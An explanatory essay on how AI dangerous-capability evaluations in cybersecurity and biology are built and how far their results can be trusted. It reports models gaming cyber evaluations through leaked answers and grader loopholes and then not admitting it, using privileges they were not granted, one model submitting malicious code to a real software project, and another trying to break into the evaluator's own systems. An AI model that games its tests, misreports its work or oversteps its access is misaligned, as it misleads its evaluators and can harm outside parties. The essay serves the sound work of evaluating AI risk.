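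Harder sets are following the same course. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own capture-the-flag tasks at several difficulty levels. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months.

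Models' failures on capture-the-flag tasks used to help rule out risk. Anthropic described one group of these tasks, which involves breaking into insecure software on a remote server, as effective for this purpose, reasoning that a model without this skill is unlikely to help with real operations, where the software is more complex and changes often. Opus 4.6 solved five of the seven tasks in that group, so the results could no longer rule out much. The results also could not establish that the model was able to attack a company, because each task covers one skill in isolation.

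### Simulated networks

To test longer attacks, AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, with a planted chain of weaknesses. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

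A model must be highly reliable to finish a chain this long. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need about a 96 percent chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten. An otherwise weak model that found a shortcut around one step would still be unlikely to finish, so a completed range is better evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack than a solved capture-the-flag task is.

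The simulated company was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A failure on a range is harder to interpret. Mythos Preview at first could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first in the chain, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), notes that the version released to partners in April did complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. This later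 result came within two months and showed that the first failure was not a limit on the released model. Some early tests had used a weaker version, which may explain the change.

AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens could get further than the model did in the evaluation.

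### Known flaws in real software

Other tests use flaws that arose naturally in real software and that someone has since found and fixed. As in a planted task, the answer is known in advance. *ExploitGym* has 898 such tasks, with flaws from the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system), a browser component and ordinary programs. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to develop it into a working attack, called an exploit.

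Natural flaws, unlike planted ones, aren't guaranteed to be exploitable. Some can crash a program but may never let an attacker take control of it. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 percent of their flaws permit the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65 percent as a perfect score. A model that exploited half of the 898 flaws would therefore have exploited about 77 percent of those estimated to be exploitable. Without such an estimate, an evaluator would mistake failures on impossible tasks for limits of the model.

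*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 known flaws from two browser engines, which run the programs in web pages, and the Linux kernel. The model receives the vulnerable source code, the location to examine and the type of flaw, and has 90 minutes to write a program that triggers the flaw. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, 58 percent.

Grading was difficult because a program can crash the software through a flaw other than the intended one. On the 103 flaws in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, GPT-5.5 produced a crash in 58 cases. A common stricter rule gives credit only if the crash disappears after the official repair, which left 18. This rule rejects valid solutions when, for example, the repaired version still has a closely related flaw. The final count of 49 combined a language model's judgment with manual checks. The same attempts would therefore score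 17, 48 or 56 percent depending on the grading method.

The time limit had a large effect too. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39 percent of the Linux tasks overall, but 91 percent of those it finished within 90 minutes. It ran out of time on 80 of the 137 tasks. The tasks it finished were probably easier, so more time would not have raised its overall score to 91 percent. Still, it may have failed many tasks only because it was slow, and a slow model could still be dangerous if an attacker can wait.

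### Solutions the evaluator did not intend

A hidden string makes a capture-the-flag task easy to grade, but it doesn't show how the model got the string. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched records of its past evaluations for successes that bypassed the intended work. Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of these successes in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In one, the model finds information that gives away the solution, such as a published answer. In the other, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task was meant to require.

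At least 0.3 percent of CAISI's Cybench runs succeeded through the first kind of cheating. On an internal test based on known flaws in web software, at least 4.8 percent succeeded through the second. These are percentages of all runs, including failed ones, so cheating accounted for a larger share of the successful runs. In the example with even odds, if cheating raised the pass rate of incapable models by 4.8 points, from 5 to 9.8 percent, the chance that a passing model was capable would fall from 95 to 90 percent. That loss is modest, but the figures are lower bounds, and a loophole in a particular task could have a much larger effect.

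CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it undermines the measurement, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. NIST, which houses CAISI, explains that validity depends on the evaluator's intent. Loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions may score lower than one that doesn't.

AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it had checked for cheating tried it in some cyber evaluations. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The rate of attempts did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI's staff read the records before publishing a capability result, and to their knowledge no cheating has inflated a published score. They acknowledge that this check may become less effective as models improve.

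SEC-bench Pro shows more clearly whether a model needed such a solution. In an early version, the researchers ran every submitted program with full control of the machine, although an attacker could have reached many of the flaws from an ordinary account. When they reran the credited successes on those flaws with ordinary privileges, 49 of GPT-5.5's 73 and 43 of GPT-5.4's 46 no longer worked.

They then reran the models without internet access and with ordinary privileges enforced. GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98 flaws and GPT-5.4 solved 48. Most of GPT-5.5's original successes had relied on privileges it should not have had, yet it did at least as well without them. The researchers changed the grading and the internet access at the same time, so the totals are not strictly comparable. Even so, GPT-5.5 had evidently used a shortcut it usually didn't need. An evaluator who discarded the 49 faulty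 successes without rerunning the models would have greatly underestimated GPT-5.5.

### FrontierCyber

In late June 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, released a benchmark with no planted flaws. *FrontierCyber* describes tasks in which a model attacks real phones, databases, browsers and other systems, many of them in their current versions. The model gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and a fixed starting position, but no hint of where a flaw might be. Some tasks use older versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels these tasks separately.

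The evaluator still hides a string where only a successful attacker could read it, so success is easy to verify even though nobody planned the route. Irregular also places markers along the way to detect partial progress. For example, a web browser should not be able to tell which other apps are on a phone, so testers install an app with an unusual name. If the model working through the browser mentions that name, it has probably found a way around a protection.

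Irregular says this design gives up an advantage of planted flaws, whose known difficulty bounds a model's capability from above and below. The difficulty of a planted flaw is less certain than Irregular suggests, since a task can have an easier solution than its author intended, but the author knows that a solution exists and roughly what it involves. For FrontierCyber, Irregular has to predict difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and how thoroughly people have already searched it for flaws. It then compares these predictions with what models achieve.

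Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for two OpenAI models. The first four rows of the table show FrontierCyber's predicted levels of difficulty. CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios, and the last three rows cover shorter tasks that each test a particular skill.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
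| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Overall, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Two of the three groups of short tasks were too easy to show an improvement of this size, because the older model had already solved most of the tasks in them.

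The predicted difficulty levels did not consistently match model performance. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones. Irregular doesn't report how many tasks each level contains, so some of this may be due to chance. It advises reading results across the whole set rather than relying on any single rating.

The successes are still strong evidence. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser's engine and a current mobile device. No answer key existed for those flaws, so the model can't have looked one up. For the browser attack, however, the testers had turned off a protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

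The zeros at the Elite level are much less informative. The model may lack the skill, it may have needed more time, or those systems may have no exploitable flaw that can be reached from the starting position. Planting a flaw would let the evaluator rule out the last explanation.

A task that uses a real system may also become harder once a company repairs a flaw, or easier once someone publishes the flaw. Irregular therefore warns against comparing one model's results from June with another's from September, even on the same version of the benchmark.

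### Benchmark scores and real-world findings

Epoch AI's June 2026 review compared benchmark results for Mythos Preview with what organizations found when they used it. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting one that is already known. An attacker usually needs both skills, but most of the benchmarks test the second.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, although the intervals overlap, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Some commentators had earlier judged the two models about equal. They had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker early version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both models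 scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Across 21 notable organizations, public disclosures of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. The increase could reflect a model much better at finding flaws, or it could reflect greater effort, since Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort.

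People had examined the code of the software library curl unusually thoroughly, including with several AI tools, before its maintainers received results from Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier AI tools were already very good.

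The curl result is ambiguous because nobody knows how many flaws remained. The one the model found could have been the only one or one of fifty. An evaluator who plants 50 flaws knows how many of them the model missed, although models may find planted and natural flaws at different rates. When Epoch AI wrote its review, the best models had saturated every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code. It concluded that Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

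The benchmarks accurately measured the skill they tested. They would have been a misleading measure of how many more flaws organizations could find with the new model, because that number depends partly on spending and on how many flaws are left.

### Errors in laboratory protocols

Some biological evaluations plant an error in a laboratory protocol, the written instructions for an experiment. For BioLP-bench, published in 2024, Igor Ivanov took protocols for common biological research, made several harmless changes to each, and added one mistake that would make the experiment fail, which the model has to identify. The harmless changes make it harder for a model that has memorized the published original to find the mistake just by comparing the two versions.

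ProtocolQA is part of a larger set of biology questions from the research organization FutureHouse. Each question describes a disappointing result from an altered protocol, and the model must identify a fix for the procedure. The original questions are multiple choice, so a model can sometimes succeed by eliminating implausible options. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require a short written answer and used the new version to assess biological risk before releasing models.

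Human experts fail most of the questions on these tests, so a model's failure on a single question is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Experts found the fatal mistake in BioLP-bench only about 38 percent of the time, and the median expert scored 42 percent on OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA. The protocols may fall outside their specialties, or the questions may leave out information they would normally have. Suppose a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable, and that capable models also pass a given question 38 percent of the time and incapable ones 5 percent. A model that failed the question would still have about a 39 percent chance of being capable. A low score over many questions would be stronger evidence, but only if it is low compared with the experts' scores, not just with 100 percent.

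That comparison is no longer very reassuring. In 2025, xAI reported that its Grok 4 model had scored above the experts on BioLP-bench. Such a result shows that a model can find errors in written procedures, which is part of laboratory work, but not that it could guide a beginner through an experiment. In the test, the solver knows that the text contains an error, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment also has to consider the materials, the equipment and their own technique.

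Developers now combine automated tests with studies that involve people. Anthropic's biological evaluations of Opus 4.6 included questioning by experts and uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known biological or chemical weapons but not as having crossed the higher threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It defined the higher threshold as functionally replacing the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Planted-error tasks can't settle whether a model has crossed that threshold, because a model could be excellent at finding errors in common protocols and still fall far short of replacing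 those experts.

### The case for keeping planted tasks

Planted tasks remain useful partly because they are safer. A flaw in an invented network endangers nobody, and an evaluator can test laboratory troubleshooting on ordinary research methods instead of dangerous ones. By contrast, a model that succeeds on FrontierCyber finds flaws in products that people are using. Irregular has to report these flaws to the manufacturers and withhold the details, so other researchers can't check its results.

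Internet access adds further risk. In July 2026, AISI tested models with the open internet available and the developers' safety filters off, to imitate what a skilled attacker could do. Its security staff then discovered data leaving one of the test systems. During that test, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project, though AISI says no harm resulted. A closed network with planted flaws would have made this much less likely, but the test would have been less realistic. Planting flaws doesn't contain a model by itself, however. In an earlier AISI evaluation, a faulty setup made a task impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's own systems.

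Planted tasks are also easier to repeat and grade. An evaluator can keep a private network unchanged for years and run every new model on it under the same conditions. Despite building an alternative, Irregular calls such controlled tests essential. It recommends them for confirming that a model has reached a certain level, measuring particular skills, comparing smaller models and detecting when a new version is worse.

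A pass on a planted task is good evidence that a model has a specific skill under the test's conditions, provided someone has read the record of the run and confirmed how the model succeeded. Passes on several different tasks, or on one task with a long chain of steps, are better evidence, but even they don't establish that the model could attack a defended target.

Failing a planted task is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators can strengthen this evidence by giving the same task to people known to have the skill, because the share who pass estimates how often the task would detect a capable model. They can also raise the time and token limits until the model stops improving, check that it isn't refusing or deliberately failing, and use several tasks whose quirks are unrelated. Even then, failure rules out a harmful act only if the act requires the skill being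 tested. For example, a model that can't find new software flaws may still help an attacker exploit known ones on unpatched computers.
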